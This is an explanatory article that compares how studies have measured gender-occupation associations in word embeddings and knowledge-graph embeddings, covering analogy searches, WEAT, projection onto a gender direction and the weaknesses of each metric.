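# Gender and occupation in word embeddings and knowledge-graph embeddings: a comparison of the findings

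## How text and knowledge graphs represent gender and occupation

Word embeddings and knowledge-graph embeddings both represent information as vectors, which are lists of numbers that a computer can compare and add. A word embedding gives each word a vector learned from text, such as news articles. A knowledge-graph embedding gives a vector to each person, place or occupation in a database of facts such as "Marie Curie, occupation, chemist". Search engines, question-answering systems and other language software have used both.

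Word embeddings and knowledge-graph embeddings both carry gender-occupation associations, which are measurable tendencies to link an occupation with men or with women. Researchers have documented these associations in word embeddings since 2016 and in knowledge-graph embeddings since 2019. Counting the matches between the two lists of occupations is not a reliable way to compare the findings, because the vectors are computed from different data in different ways and papers define "bias" differently.

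### Vectors learned from text

Words with similar meanings tend to appear near the same words. "Nurse" and "doctor" both occur near "hospital" and "patient", so a program trained to predict neighbouring words can do so better by giving the two similar vectors. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) applies this idea in word2vec, a family of methods developed at Google. One version, the continuous bag-of-words model, averages the vectors of the surrounding words (four on each side worked best) and uses the average to predict the word in the middle. The other, skip-gram, uses the middle word to predict the words up to ten positions away in each direction, sampling nearer ones more often. The vectors start out as random numbers, and the program is not told what any word means or which words refer to women. After each prediction,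 the training procedure adjusts the vectors slightly to make the right answer more probable, and it repeats this over millions or billions of words.

Predicting one word out of a vocabulary of a million is slow. A follow-up paper, *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues, 2013), introduced a faster method called negative sampling, in which the model only has to distinguish a real neighbour from a few random words.

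GloVe, which Jeffrey Pennington, Richard Socher and Christopher Manning published in 2014, first counts how often each pair of words occurs within a few words of each other across the whole corpus. It then fits the vectors so that the dot product of two words' vectors (the sum of the products of their matching numbers) comes close to the logarithm of the pair's count, after an adjustment for each word. In both methods, all the evidence about an occupation comes from the words near its name.

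The differences between word vectors are as informative as the vectors themselves. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a point whose nearest word is "queen". Mikolov and colleagues expected good vectors to capture gender in this way, and their test included a category of man-woman pairs, such as brother and sister against grandson and granddaughter. The training method made a large difference to the results. With the same training text, accuracy on the test's questions about meaning was 55% for skip-gram and 24% for the bag-of-words model.

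To say how close two words are, researchers normally use cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Here |u| is the length of u. The result is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Suppose that, in an invented two-dimensional space, "nurse" is (3, 4), "woman" is (5, 12) and "man" is (12, 5). The lengths are 5, 13 and 13. The similarity of "nurse" to "woman" is (15 + 48) / 65, or about 0.97, and its similarity to "man" is (36 + 20) / 65, or about 0.86. Both are high. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) point out in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* that a nurse, a woman and a man are all human beings, so closeness to "woman" proves nothing on its own. The gap between the two figures suggests a gender association. The vectors they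 use, a word2vec set that Google trained on news articles, have 300 dimensions and cover three million words and phrases, but the arithmetic is the same.

### Vectors learned from recorded facts

A knowledge graph stores facts as triples of a head entity, a relation and a tail entity, such as (Marie Curie, occupation, chemist). In Wikidata, the open knowledge graph behind Wikipedia and its sister projects, entities have identifiers that begin with Q (Albert Einstein is Q937) and relations have identifiers that begin with P (country of citizenship is P27). Even after some filtering, the version of Wikidata that Das and Soni (2025) used in *Social Biases in Knowledge Representations of Wikidata* had 1.32 billion triples about 93 million entities. Many other studies use extracts from Freebase, a similar graph that closed in 2016 and passed its data to Wikidata. These extracts range from FB13,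 with 13 kinds of relation and about 75,000 entities, to FB5M, with more than five million entities.

Knowledge graphs are incomplete, and knowledge-graph embeddings are mainly used to predict the missing facts, a task called link prediction. Some missing facts follow directly from recorded ones, as a person's country of birth follows from their city of birth. Others can only be estimated as more or less likely. *Complex Embeddings for Simple Link Prediction* (Trouillon, Welbl and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of John, who was born in Athens and may or may not have Greek nationality. A missing occupation is of this second kind, so it has to be predicted from whatever else the graph records about the person, which can include gender.

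To make such guesses, a model needs a score function, a formula that rates how likely a triple is to be true. The simplest well-known one belongs to TransE, a model that Bordes, Usunier and colleagues introduced in 2013 in *Translating Embeddings for Modeling Multi-relational Data*. They were partly influenced by word2vec. They had noticed that in word embeddings, the vector from a country to its capital is roughly the same for every country, and they built a model that enforces this pattern. TransE represents each relation as a vector. If a triple is true, the head vector plus the relation vector should be close to the tail vector, and the score is the negative of the distance between that sum and the tail vector.

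A knowledge-graph model compares a person with an occupation only through a relation. Suppose a person is at (1, 2) and the relation "has occupation" is the step (3, 1), so their sum is (4, 3). An occupation's score is the negative of its distance from that sum. "Engineer" at (4, 4) is 1 away and scores −1, while "nurse" at (1, 3) is 3 away and scores −3. The model therefore ranks engineer higher, even though the person's own position is much closer to nurse (a distance of 1) than to engineer (about 3.6). *Measuring social bias in knowledge graph embeddings* (Fisher, Palfrey and colleagues, 2019) uses a similar illustration to argue that plain distance, the main measure in the word-embedding studies, is the wrong measure for graphs.

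Training works by contrast, much as negative sampling does. For each true triple the program makes a corrupted one by replacing the head or the tail with a random entity, and it adjusts the vectors unless the true triple already beats the false one by a set margin. With a margin of 1, the example above needs no adjustment, since engineer beats nurse by 2. If the corrupted triple had put "surveyor" in the tail, at (4, 1.5), engineer would win by only half a unit and the program would move the vectors. (TransE also holds every entity vector to length 1, which the example ignores.)

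Bordes and colleagues tested the result by hiding one end of a known triple, scoring every entity in the graph as a replacement and noting where the correct one ranked. On FB15k, a Freebase extract with 14,951 entities, the correct answer was in the top ten 47% of the time. That figure excludes other true answers from the ranking, since placing them above the expected answer is not an error. For example, if the expected answer for Leonardo da Vinci's occupation is "engineer", "painter" is also correct and may rank higher.

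Leonardo is a problem for TransE in another way. His vector plus "has occupation" should equal both painter and engineer, which pushes the two occupations together. Wang, Zhang and colleagues show in *Knowledge Graph Embedding by Translating on Hyperplanes* that the problem is general, because if many heads share a relation and a tail, a perfect fit would give them all the same vector. Their argument has a consequence for gender. If a male engineer fits perfectly, his vector plus "has gender" equals male and his vector plus "has occupation" equals engineer, so the two relations determine the difference between engineer and male. If a female engineer also fits perfectly, the difference between engineer and female must be the same, which is possible only if male and female are the same point. In practice the fit is never perfect, and training produces a compromise in which, other things being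 equal, the more numerous group counts for more. The numbers of men and women recorded in an occupation can therefore affect where the vectors lie, though each person's vector also has to fit that person's other facts.

Wang and colleagues' remedy, TransH, gives each relation its own flat surface and compares the projections of entities onto it. If w is a vector of length 1 at right angles to the surface, the projection of an entity's vector h is h − (w · h)w. When w is (0, 1), painter at (4, 3) and engineer at (4, 5) have the same projection, (4, 0). Leonardo can therefore be linked to both occupations while their original vectors remain different.

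ComplEx, the model of Trouillon and colleagues, multiplies the matching components of head, relation and tail and adds up the products, instead of treating the relation as a step from head to tail. An older model, DistMult, does this with ordinary numbers. Because the order of multiplication makes no difference, DistMult gives "Marie Curie, occupation, chemist" the same score as "chemist, occupation, Marie Curie". ComplEx uses complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part, and reverses the sign of the tail's imaginary part before multiplying, so swapping head and tail changes the score. ComplEx has no predicted position for the tail from which to measure an error, so a distance test borrowed from word embeddings suits it even less than it suits TransE.

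### The same occupation in the two sources

In a news corpus "nurse" appears in stories about pay, in advice addressed to nobody in particular and in reviews of novels. It is also a verb, and people nurse grudges and drinks. A fixed word vector blends all of these uses. In a knowledge graph, "nurse" the occupation is one entity, and what surrounds it is mostly a set of named individuals. Fisher and colleagues counted 1,896 women and 212 men with that occupation in their copy of Wikidata. (A few of the individuals are presumably fictional, since the occupations in the same data include "supervillain".)

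Simple phrase counts can misrepresent the gender makeup of an occupation. Bolukbasi and colleagues note that "male nurse" is several times more frequent than "female nurse" because writers mention what is unusual and leave the expected unsaid, which linguists call reporting bias. Word embeddings partly avoid this bias because they draw on all the contexts in which a word appears, not a single phrase. In the Google News vectors, "nurse" is closer to "female" than to "male". A knowledge graph avoids the bias because its editors enter a woman's gender in the same field whether or not it is surprising. However, it has a selection problem, since it includes only the nurses someone thought worth an entry.

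Text also gives well-known people more weight than a knowledge graph does. A famous surgeon may appear in thousands of news sentences, each of which influences the embedding of "surgeon". In the graph, that surgeon and a little-known colleague each have one occupation triple.

In text, gender is spread over pronouns, family words, first names and job titles such as "businesswoman". To find a gender direction, a vector that points from male to female, researchers have to choose word pairs such as "he" and "she" or "father" and "mother" and combine their differences, and the choice of pairs is open to dispute. In the graph studies, gender is usually two entities, male and female, and Bourli (2021), in *Bias in Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, subtracts the vector of one from that of the other. Bourli argues that these two entities hold all the gender information in the graph, because every man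 is linked to one and every woman to the other. This is probably too strong, because a triple that places someone in a women's football team also carries information about gender, and it shapes that person's vector without involving either entity.

### Three things called "bias"

"Bias" sometimes means only an association that a model has encoded. Aylin Caliskan and colleagues, whose 2017 paper introduced the best-known test for word embeddings, describe bias in machine learning as "prior information, a necessary prerequisite for intelligent action". In this sense "queen" has a female bias, which nobody would want to remove. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore separate gender-specific words, such as "brother" or "businesswoman", from words that are neutral by definition, such as "flight attendant", and treat an association as a fault only in the neutral words. Fisher and colleagues had the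 same difficulty with "nun" and "baritone", and declined to draw up a fixed list because they held that the right answer depends on the user and the application.

Elsewhere, "bias" means a departure from a stated statistic, so whether an occupation counts as biased depends on the statistic chosen. Bourli compares an "equal number" rule, under which an occupation is unbiased if it has as many women as men, with an "equal opportunity" rule, under which it is unbiased if the same fraction of all women and of all men hold it. For example, in a graph with 800 men and 200 women, where 80 of the men and 40 of the women are teachers, teaching leans male two to one by the equal number rule. By the equal opportunity rule it leans female, since 20% of the women teach and only 10% of the men. The disagreement comes entirely from the base rate, the share of each gender in the graph as a whole, and in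 Wikidata men outnumber women by a wide margin. Das and Soni use "equal opportunity" to mean that a model recognises the true holders of an occupation equally often whether they are women or men, so a graph could meet one definition of the term and fail the other.

Finally, "bias" can mean harm. Kraft and Usbeck (2022), in *The Lifecycle of "Facts"*, a survey of social bias in knowledge graphs, distinguish the unfair distribution of chances and resources from insulting, distorted or missing representation. The embedding papers mostly illustrate harm with plausible but hypothetical scenarios. Bolukbasi and colleagues imagine a search engine that ranks John's student page above Mary's for a computer science query because the vectors put "John" closer to programming. Fisher and colleagues imagine a fact-checker that is slower to accept that a woman is a politician. Calado (2025), in *Some Myths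 About Bias*, objects to inferring harm directly from a similarity score. The strength of an association does not show whether it demeans anyone, and a link between femininity and motherhood may describe, stereotype or crowd out other descriptions depending on where it appears. The objection is fair. A high score is a reason to investigate separately whether there is harm.

Correcting the errors in a graph would not solve the problem either, because a model can draw false conclusions from accurate data. Kraft and Usbeck give the example of a graph that contains only male US presidents. The graph is factual, but a model that learns from it will infer that people of other genders cannot or will not become president, although US law allows them to. The inference is bad because a list of past presidents is poor evidence about who is allowed to become one.

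How much harm this pattern does depends on how it is used. Gender is useful evidence when a model fills in a missing entry about a nineteenth-century politician, and a model that ignored it would predict less accurately. The same pattern does damage when a model is used to judge a living candidate. Kraft and Usbeck conclude that knowledge graphs may serve as records of historical fact but are unfit for inference about many human attributes, and they would rather reason from the world as it should be. One can accept the presidential example without going quite that far, since someone still has to decide what the world should be for each occupation. Kraft and Usbeck also note that the popular graphs are not fully factual, because they cover some groups of people much better than others.

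### Why the studies use two genders

Nearly all of this research sorts people and words into male and female. Devinney, Björklund and Björklund (2022), in *Theories of "Gender" in NLP Bias Research*, read 176 papers on gender bias in natural language processing. In their first batch, 118 of 126 papers treated gender as binary, and in a later batch, 41 of 50 did. About half of the papers in each batch did not define gender. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024), a thesis that reviews 304 papers, also finds that most treat gender as binary. Among the knowledge-graph embedding studies they surveyed, Kraft and Usbeck found none that went beyond these two categories.

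Some of the reasons for treating gender as binary are practical. English-language studies identify gender through pronouns, first names and matched word pairs, and the usual lists of these have two columns, one male and one female. Das and Soni include only male and female because Wikidata records too few people of any other gender to compare occupation by occupation. Habit also plays a part. Devinney and colleagues quote researchers who assumed two genders to stay compatible with existing datasets. The datasets from such studies then give later researchers the same reason to assume two genders. Nine papers in the later batch allowed for more than two genders in theory, but more than half of them ran into limits in practice.

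The geometry is also binary. A gender direction is a line between two points, one male and one female, and every occupation has a position along it. The only position available for a non-binary person is the middle, which is misleading because "neutral" occupations are also there. The associations these studies report are therefore contrasts between men and women, as identified by pronouns and names in text or by an editor's entry in a graph.

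## Analogy tests

Researchers can test for gender-occupation associations with the same arithmetic that turned "king" into "queen". In the usual query, they supply three words and look for the fourth, as in "man is to doctor as woman is to what?" In a pair search, they supply only "she" and "he" and look for any two words that differ in the same way, such as "nurse" and "surgeon". Critics of analogies have mostly attacked the usual query, but the best evidence from word embeddings comes from a pair search.

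### Pairs from news text

Bolukbasi and colleagues designed their pair search so that nobody has to decide in advance which occupations to ask about. They scaled every word vector to length 1 and gave each pair of words, x and y, a score:

S(x, y) = cos(she − he, x − y) if |x − y| ≤ 1, and 0 otherwise

The score is high when the step from y to x runs nearly parallel to the step from "he" to "she". The distance limit of 1 keeps x and y related in meaning, because two vectors of length 1 are that close only if the angle between them is 60 degrees or less.

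Suppose that in two dimensions the step from "he" to "she" points along (1, 0), and that "nurse" is at (0.6, 0.8), "surgeon" at (0, 1) and "admiral" at (−0.8, 0.6). The difference between nurse and surgeon is (0.6, −0.2), which has a length of 0.63 and a cosine of 0.95 with the gender step. Nurse and admiral have a higher cosine, 0.99, but they are 1.41 apart, which exceeds the distance limit, so they score 0. Without the limit, extreme words would dominate the results. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that for the vast majority of words, the best male-to-female partner was "her".

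The search covered 26,377 common lower-case words and phrases from the Google News vectors, allowed each x to appear only once and kept the 150 best pairs. Ten crowd workers in the United States then judged whether each pair made sense as an analogy and whether it reflected a gender stereotype. A pair could get votes on both questions. Hairdresser and barber, for example, got six votes for making sense and five for reflecting a stereotype.

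At least five workers rated 72 of the 150 pairs appropriate. Most of these differ in gender by definition, like queen and king or waitress and waiter. The paper also reports that at least five workers saw a stereotype in 29 pairs, or 19%. In its appendix, however, 38 pairs (25%) have at least five stereotype votes, and 29 have at least six.

About ten of the 29 pairs contrast two kinds of work. All ten workers called midwife/doctor a stereotype. Nine said the same of registered nurse/physician, nurse/surgeon and pediatrician/orthopedic surgeon, and eight did for interior designer/architect and nanny/chauffeur. The other pairs cover topics such as sport, clothes and temperament (softball/baseball, skirts/shorts, sassy/snappy).

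The votes on nurses deserve some caution because the rating form gave the workers two examples of a stereotype, one of which was that doctors are men and nurses are women. After that example, few workers would have failed to call nurse and surgeon a stereotype. The form gave no such example about architects or chauffeurs, so the votes on those pairs are better evidence of what the workers themselves thought.

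### The answer the code forbids

The most famous analogy from the 2016 paper is the one in its title, man is to computer programmer as woman is to homemaker. Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, trace it to the usual query. It did not come from the pair search, because that search began with the 50,000 most frequent entries in the Google News vectors and "computer programmer" ranks 57,255th.

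For "man is to doctor as woman is to what?", the usual query looks for the word d with the highest value of

cos(d, woman) − cos(d, man) + cos(d, doctor)

The standard code excludes the three input words from the candidate answers. For the query "he is to doctor as she is to", it therefore cannot return "doctor", which is arguably the unbiased answer, and it returned "nurse". When Nissim and colleagues allowed the input words as answers, the same query returned "doctor", and the query about the computer programmer returned "computer programmer" instead of "homemaker".

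Bolukbasi and colleagues acknowledge the restriction in an appendix, where they explain that the nearest word is often the one the query started from. The restriction does no harm in a puzzle about kings and queens, because the solution has four different words. It matters when a reader takes "nurse" as the model's top answer, because "nurse" is only the highest-ranked of the words the code allowed.

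Lifting the restriction does not produce a fair test either. On the standard set of analogy questions, which have known answers, accuracy fell from 74% to 21% when the input words could be returned. The typical error was "man is to king as woman is to king". This error does not show that the vectors have lost the difference between kings and queens, and a reply of "doctor" is likewise poor evidence that they contain no association between gender and medicine. Nissim and colleagues accept that word embeddings encode human biases, but they object to using analogies to find them.

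Zhang, Sneyd and Stevenson (2020) go further and attribute the homemaker result to word similarity rather than to bias in society. Similarity could produce the result because, under the analogy formula, a word much closer to "woman" than to "man" needs only a modest similarity to "computer programmer" to score highest. On that reading, the analogy still shows a gender association for "homemaker", but it provides little evidence about programmers.

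The objection applies to every 2016 result that came from a three-word query. Besides the title, these include "father is to doctor as mother is to nurse" and the same analogy with "he" and "she". The objection does not apply to the 150 rated pairs, because a pair search is meant to find two different words separated by something like gender, not the best female counterpart of "doctor". The search cannot return "doctor" paired with itself, since the difference between a word and itself is zero and has no direction. The workers' votes are a check on what separates the two words in each pair.

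The settings of a pair search affect what it finds. Nissim and colleagues fixed one word as "doctor" and varied the distance limit and the vocabulary size. With the original settings, the female partner was "midwife". With half the vocabulary it was "nurse", and with twice the vocabulary it was "gynecologist", a word that had just missed the original vocabulary cut-off. Tightening the distance limit to 0.8 with the smaller vocabulary gave "doctors", and loosening it to 1.2 gave "woman".

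Another doubt is that "gynecologist" may appear because the patients are women, not because the doctors are. The usual query for "man is to doctor as dog is to" gives "veterinarian", a doctor who treats dogs. "Midwife" could likewise reflect the patients. All ten workers recognised a stereotype in midwife and doctor, but their votes don't establish whether the vectors associate midwifery with women because women do the work or because women receive the care.

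Researchers also choose which answers to publish. Nissim and colleagues describe a 2019 study of racial stereotypes in which Thomas Manzini and colleagues accidentally ran a query backwards and still found an example that fitted their hypothesis by looking further down the list of answers. Manzini and colleagues corrected the error in later versions. A pair search with a fixed cut-off and published votes leaves much less room for choosing answers selectively.

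### Pairs from Wikidata

Bourli first applied the pair search to a knowledge graph in a short conference paper of 2020, written with Evaggelia Pitoura. As Kraft and Usbeck give the formula from that paper, it adds the vector r for the relation "has occupation" to both differences:

cos(man + r − woman, x + r − y)

Adding the same vector r to both differences is questionable because it tends to make them more similar. For example, if the gender difference is (1, 0) and the occupation difference is (0, 1), their cosine is 0. Adding r = (1, 1) to each gives (2, 1) and (1, 2), whose cosine is 0.8. The best pair in the 2020 paper was fashion model for women and businessperson for men.

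Bourli's thesis from the following year drops r and returns to the 2016 formula, but it replaces "she" and "he" with the entities "female" and "male" and raises the distance limit from 1 to 2. It uses a part of Wikidata with about 16 million triples and 500 occupations. The table combines the five best pairs under TransE with the five best under TransH. A dash means the pair was not in that model's top five.

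| Female side | Male side | TransE score | TransH score |
|---|---|---|---|
| model | engineer | 0.91 | 0.67 |
| model | businessperson | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| model | film director | 0.91 | – |
| model | composer | 0.88 | – |
| beauty pageant contestant | engineer | 0.88 | – |
| model | rugby union player | – | 0.63 |
| model | Australian rules football player | – | 0.61 |
| model | priest | – | 0.60 |

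The scores are too high to be due to chance. The vectors have 100 dimensions, and the cosine between two random directions in that space is usually within about 0.2 of zero. There are about 250,000 ordered pairs of the 500 occupations, and if their directions were random, even the highest cosine would probably be below 0.5. The square of the cosine is the share of the squared distance between two occupations that lies along the gender direction. For model and engineer, it is about 83% under TransE and 45% under TransH.

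The lower TransH scores are probably a better guide to bias than the TransE scores. When Bourli measured how far each occupation lies along the gender direction, the TransH results closely followed the gender gaps recorded in the graph, while the TransE results hardly followed them at all. The higher TransE scores therefore do not show that TransE is the more biased of the two.

"Model" is the female term in nine of the ten pairs across the two lists of five, so the lists contain far fewer than ten separate findings. If "model" has an unusual position, that affects every pair that includes it. Bolukbasi and colleagues' rule against repeating the first word would have left two pairs in the TransE list and one in the TransH list. Bourli's searches on other attributes, which used a Freebase extract, have the same problem. "Pope" appears in all ten of the top pairs that contrast Judaism with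 Catholicism.

The recorded facts support the female side of the table. The share of women in the graph who are models is 3.7 percentage points higher than the share of men. Among the occupations that lean female, only actor and singer have a larger gap. The male side is harder to explain, because the occupations that lean most towards men by the same measure are association football player, politician and university teacher, and none of them appears in the table. A pair seems to score highly only if the male occupation resembles "model" in most respects other than gender, so the search does not necessarily find the most male occupations.

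The distance limit of 2 may not exclude any pairs. The original TransE gives every entity vector a length of 1, and two vectors of that length can never be more than 2 apart. The same maximum applies to TransH's projections if the entity vectors are no longer than 1. Bourli reports that in the Freebase extract, writer and novelist are 0.1 apart under TransE, while dentist and carpenter, the thesis's example of unrelated occupations, are 1.4 apart. A limit meant to select related occupations should reject a pair like dentist and carpenter, but a limit of 2 would accept them at that distance, although distances in the Wikidata vectors could be different. Model and engineer might have passed a stricter test, but Bourli does not report the distance between them.

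Kraft and Usbeck point out that nobody rated these pairs either. They find fashion model and businessperson rather stereotypical, but they are less sure about Japanese entertainer and businessperson, another pair that ranked high in 2020. Whether a pair is stereotypical cannot be determined from its score. Under TransH, fashion model and businessperson score 0.71, and so do rabbi and pope in the search on religion, but a rabbi is Jewish and a pope Catholic by definition, just as a queen is female and a king male. In the news study, crowd workers separated definitions from stereotypes.

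The news pairs and the Wikidata pairs have nothing in common. Neither "model" nor "engineer" occurs among the 150 pairs from Google News, and "nurse" does not appear in Bourli's table. This is only weak evidence that the two sources contain different stereotypes. In a newspaper, "model" can also mean a car or an economic theory. The occupation also takes up nearly every place in a list of five, so even a strong association between women and nursing could be missing from the list.

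For word embeddings, the rated pairs are good evidence that the Google News vectors contain stereotypes Americans recognise, several of them about work, but they do not measure how strongly any one occupation is associated with men or women. The Wikidata pairs support only the narrower claim that "model" differs from a handful of other occupations largely along the male-female direction. A search with a tighter limit, no repeated words and human raters could show whether the pattern extends beyond modelling.

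## Tests of closeness to gender terms

Measuring how close an occupation's vector is to gender terms is more direct than searching for analogies. Researchers either average the vector's similarity to lists of gender terms, as in the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), or project it onto a gender direction. The results are fairly consistent across word-embedding models, but for Wikidata they have depended heavily on which model was trained on the facts.

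### The Word Embedding Association Test

*Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016; published in *Science* in 2017) introduced WEAT as a counterpart to the Implicit Association Test, a psychological test in which people sort words into categories as fast as they can. If someone sorts faster when male names share a key with career words than when they share one with family words, psychologists infer that the person associates men with careers. WEAT uses cosine similarities instead of reaction times.

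The test needs four lists of words. X and Y hold the target words, for example words about science and words about the arts. A and B hold the attribute words, for example male terms and female terms. Each target word w gets an association score:

s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B

A positive score means that w is closer, on average, to the words in A. The effect size then compares the two target lists:

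d = [mean of s over X − mean of s over Y] / standard deviation of s over X and Y together

The standard deviation measures how widely the scores spread around their average, so d expresses the gap between the lists in units of that spread. The value of d ranges from −2 to 2.

To check whether chance could produce the difference, the researcher pools the target words, then repeatedly splits them at random into two lists of the original sizes and recalculates the difference. The p-value is the share of these random splits that give a larger difference than the original lists.

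In an invented example, the vector for "he" is (1, 0), "she" is (0, 1), "engineer" is (4, 3) and "nurse" is (3, 4). "Engineer" has a similarity of 0.8 to "he" and 0.6 to "she", so its association is 0.2. The similarities for "nurse" are reversed, so its association is −0.2. The difference between the two associations is 0.4, and dividing it by their standard deviation, 0.2, gives a d of 2, the highest possible value.

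*Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* (Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst, 2019) points out that with a single word in each target list, the standard deviation is always half the gap between the two associations. The effect size d would therefore still be 2 if the associations were 0.002 and 0.001, with both words leaning very slightly towards "he". The p-value is no more informative, because two words can be divided between two lists in only two ways.

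Longer word lists make both the effect size, d, and the p-value informative. Suppose engineer and carpenter have associations of 0.3 and 0.1, and nurse and librarian have −0.2 and 0. The means are 0.2 and −0.1, the standard deviation is 0.18 and d is about 1.7. But four words can be assigned to two lists of two in only six ways, so chance alone would produce the most extreme arrangement one time in six. Eight words in each list allow 12,870 arrangements. This is why, as *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations* (2019) notes, a large effect size does not guarantee a more significant result.

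Caliskan and colleagues ran the test on GloVe vectors trained on web text. Male names were more associated with career words, such as "executive", and female names with family words, such as "home". In another test, science words leaned further toward male terms than arts words did, and the difference was statistically significant. Both findings are relative, so science words could still be closer to female terms than to male ones.

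The gendered words are the targets in the career test and the attributes in the science test. Swapping the roles doesn't change the numerator of the effect size, but it changes which words' spread is used in the denominator and which words the permutation test shuffles. The same vectors and the same four lists can therefore produce two different effect sizes, depending on which lists are the targets.

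The parallel with the psychological test also has limits. *Can We Derive Explicit and Implicit Bias from Corpus?* (2019) argues that WEAT captures a mixture of explicit and implicit bias. This seems right, since a corpus contains both opinions that writers state openly and assumptions they would not notice making.

### Scoring one occupation at a time

WEAT compares lists, so it cannot rank nurse against librarian. For that purpose Caliskan and colleagues devised a single-word version, the Word Embedding Factual Association Test (WEFAT). It takes one occupation, subtracts its average similarity to male names from its average similarity to female names, and divides by the standard deviation of its similarities to all the names:

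WEFAT(w) = [mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B] / standard deviation of cos(w, x) over A and B together

Here A is the set of female names and B the set of male names. If nurse has similarities of 0.5 and 0.4 to two female names and 0.3 and 0.2 to two male names, the difference in means is 0.2, the standard deviation is 0.11 and the score is about 1.8. An occupation with similarities of 0.31 and 0.30 to the female names and 0.29 and 0.28 to the male names gets the same score, although its difference in means is a tenth of the size. The WEFAT score therefore depends more on how cleanly the similarities to female and male names separate than on the size of the gap between them.

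Each occupation gets its own score, so researchers can compare the scores with outside statistics. *Attesting Biases and Discrimination using Language Semantics* (2019) describes how Caliskan and colleagues did this with figures from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics.

### The gender direction

Bolukbasi and colleagues measured closeness to gender with a direction instead of lists of names. The simplest such direction runs from "he" to "she". They preferred these two words for ranking occupations because both are frequent and have few other meanings. "Man", for example, is also an exclamation ("oh man!") and a verb ("man the station"), and "grandfather" can mean to exempt someone from a new regulation.

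Every pair has such quirks, so for their more general measures they combined ten: she–he, her–his, woman–man, Mary–John, herself–himself, daughter–son, mother–father, gal–guy, girl–boy and female–male. They subtracted one vector from the other in each pair and ran a principal component analysis on the differences, which finds the direction along which they vary most. One direction accounted for most of the variation. Ten random vectors had no dominant direction, which supports the idea that the pairs share something, presumably gender.

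The pairs differ in how accurately they sort gendered words. Bolukbasi and colleagues had crowd workers suggest words that are gendered by definition and words that reflect stereotypes, and kept 100 of each. For each pair, they sorted the words by which member of the pair they were closer to, then checked how often the result was correct. She–he was correct for 92% of the definitional words and 89% of the stereotypical ones. Female–male was correct for 84% and 75%, the lowest figure for stereotypes among the ten pairs. The word "male" lies on the female side of the combined direction, which the researchers speculate may be due to phrases such as "male nurse".

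Projection gives an occupation with vector w the score w · g, where g is a gender direction of length 1. If g points towards the female side, a positive score means that the occupation leans female. For example, if g is (0.6, 0.8), an occupation at (0, 1) scores 0.8 and one at (0.8, −0.6) scores 0.

Bolukbasi and colleagues tested whether their occupation ranking depended on one set of vectors by projecting occupations onto the she–he direction in both the Google News vectors and GloVe vectors trained on web pages. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.81, where 1 would mean an identical order. Since both the text and the training method differed, this is good evidence that the ranking is not specific to one model.

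The size of the associations is less clear. Bolukbasi and colleagues averaged the absolute cosine between the gender direction and 327 occupations in the Google News vectors, and got 0.08. They took this as confirmation that many occupations have a substantial gender component. But two random directions in 300 dimensions have an average absolute cosine of about 0.05, so 0.08 is not far above chance. The average could also come from a few strongly gendered occupations among many weakly gendered ones. The consistent order of the occupations is stronger evidence of bias than this figure.

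Gender can also make two words' vectors similar when neither word is a gender term. Bolukbasi and colleagues projected occupations onto the direction from "football" to "softball" and found "receptionist" near the softball end. They removed the gender component from "receptionist" and "softball", rescaled both vectors to length 1 and measured what share of the similarity this removed. Gender accounted for 67% of the similarity between these two words, compared with 20% for "bookkeeper" and "softball". At the football end, it accounted for only 2% of the similarity between "footballer" and "football", which are obviously related apart from gender.

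### Word lists, vector length and frequency

All of these measures depend on the choice of words, and Ethayarajh and colleagues show that someone could choose the words to get a desired result. WEAT scores "door" as more male than "curtain" when the attributes are "masculine" and "feminine", but as more female when they are "man" and "woman". The researchers could even make "bowtie" score as more female than "corsage" by using "girly" and "masculine".

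They describe such results as highly significant, with p-values of 0. But each target list in these examples contains one word, so the effect size had to be 2 or −2, and with only two possible arrangements the p-value had to be 0 or 0.5. The examples are a good reason to distrust WEAT with tiny lists, but they are weaker evidence against the original tests, which used longer ones. Longer lists reduce the influence of any single word, but someone still has to choose the words, and *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020) includes sensitivity to both target and attribute lists among WEAT's known problems.

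Ethayarajh and colleagues' deeper objection is that WEAT uses cosine similarity, which divides the dot product of two vectors by their lengths. In skip-gram and GloVe, the dot product reflects how often the two words occur together, with some adjustments. They argue that if an occupation has the same dot product with "he" as with "she", the training text doesn't associate it more with either gender. But a vector's length depends on the word's frequency, so the cosines can differ even when the dot products are equal. For example, if an occupation is at (1, 0), "he" at (1, 2) and "she" at (1, 1), both dot products are 1, but the cosines are 0.45 and 0.71. WEAT would then show a female association for a neutral occupation.

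Ethayarajh and colleagues conclude that WEAT systematically overestimates bias, and *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* advises caution because of their proof. The example shows that WEAT can find an association where there is none. The same distortion could also cancel a real association if the occupation's dot product with "he" were larger by just enough to offset the longer vector, so "distorts" would be safer than "overestimates". Ethayarajh and colleagues also acknowledge that the problem often goes unnoticed for gender because "man" and "woman", or "boy" and "girl", are about equally frequent in most texts. It is more serious for looser contrasts such as "pleasant" and "unpleasant".

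Ethayarajh and colleagues' alternative, the relational inner product association, is similar to Bolukbasi and colleagues' projection. It also uses the main direction of the differences between gendered pairs, but takes the inner product of this direction with the occupation's original vector, without first scaling that vector to length 1. This removes the problem with length. Researchers still have to choose the pairs, though Ethayarajh and colleagues consider the measure robust to that choice.

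The frequency of an occupation's name in the corpus can also distort its measured gender lean. Valentini and Fernandez Slezak (2023), in *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, found that measures based on skip-gram and GloVe tend to give frequent words a male lean, and that GloVe tends to give rare words a female one. The pattern remained after they shuffled the words of the corpus at random, which destroys any real association between an occupation and "he" or "she" but leaves every word as frequent as before. The pattern must therefore come from the measures and not from what people wrote.

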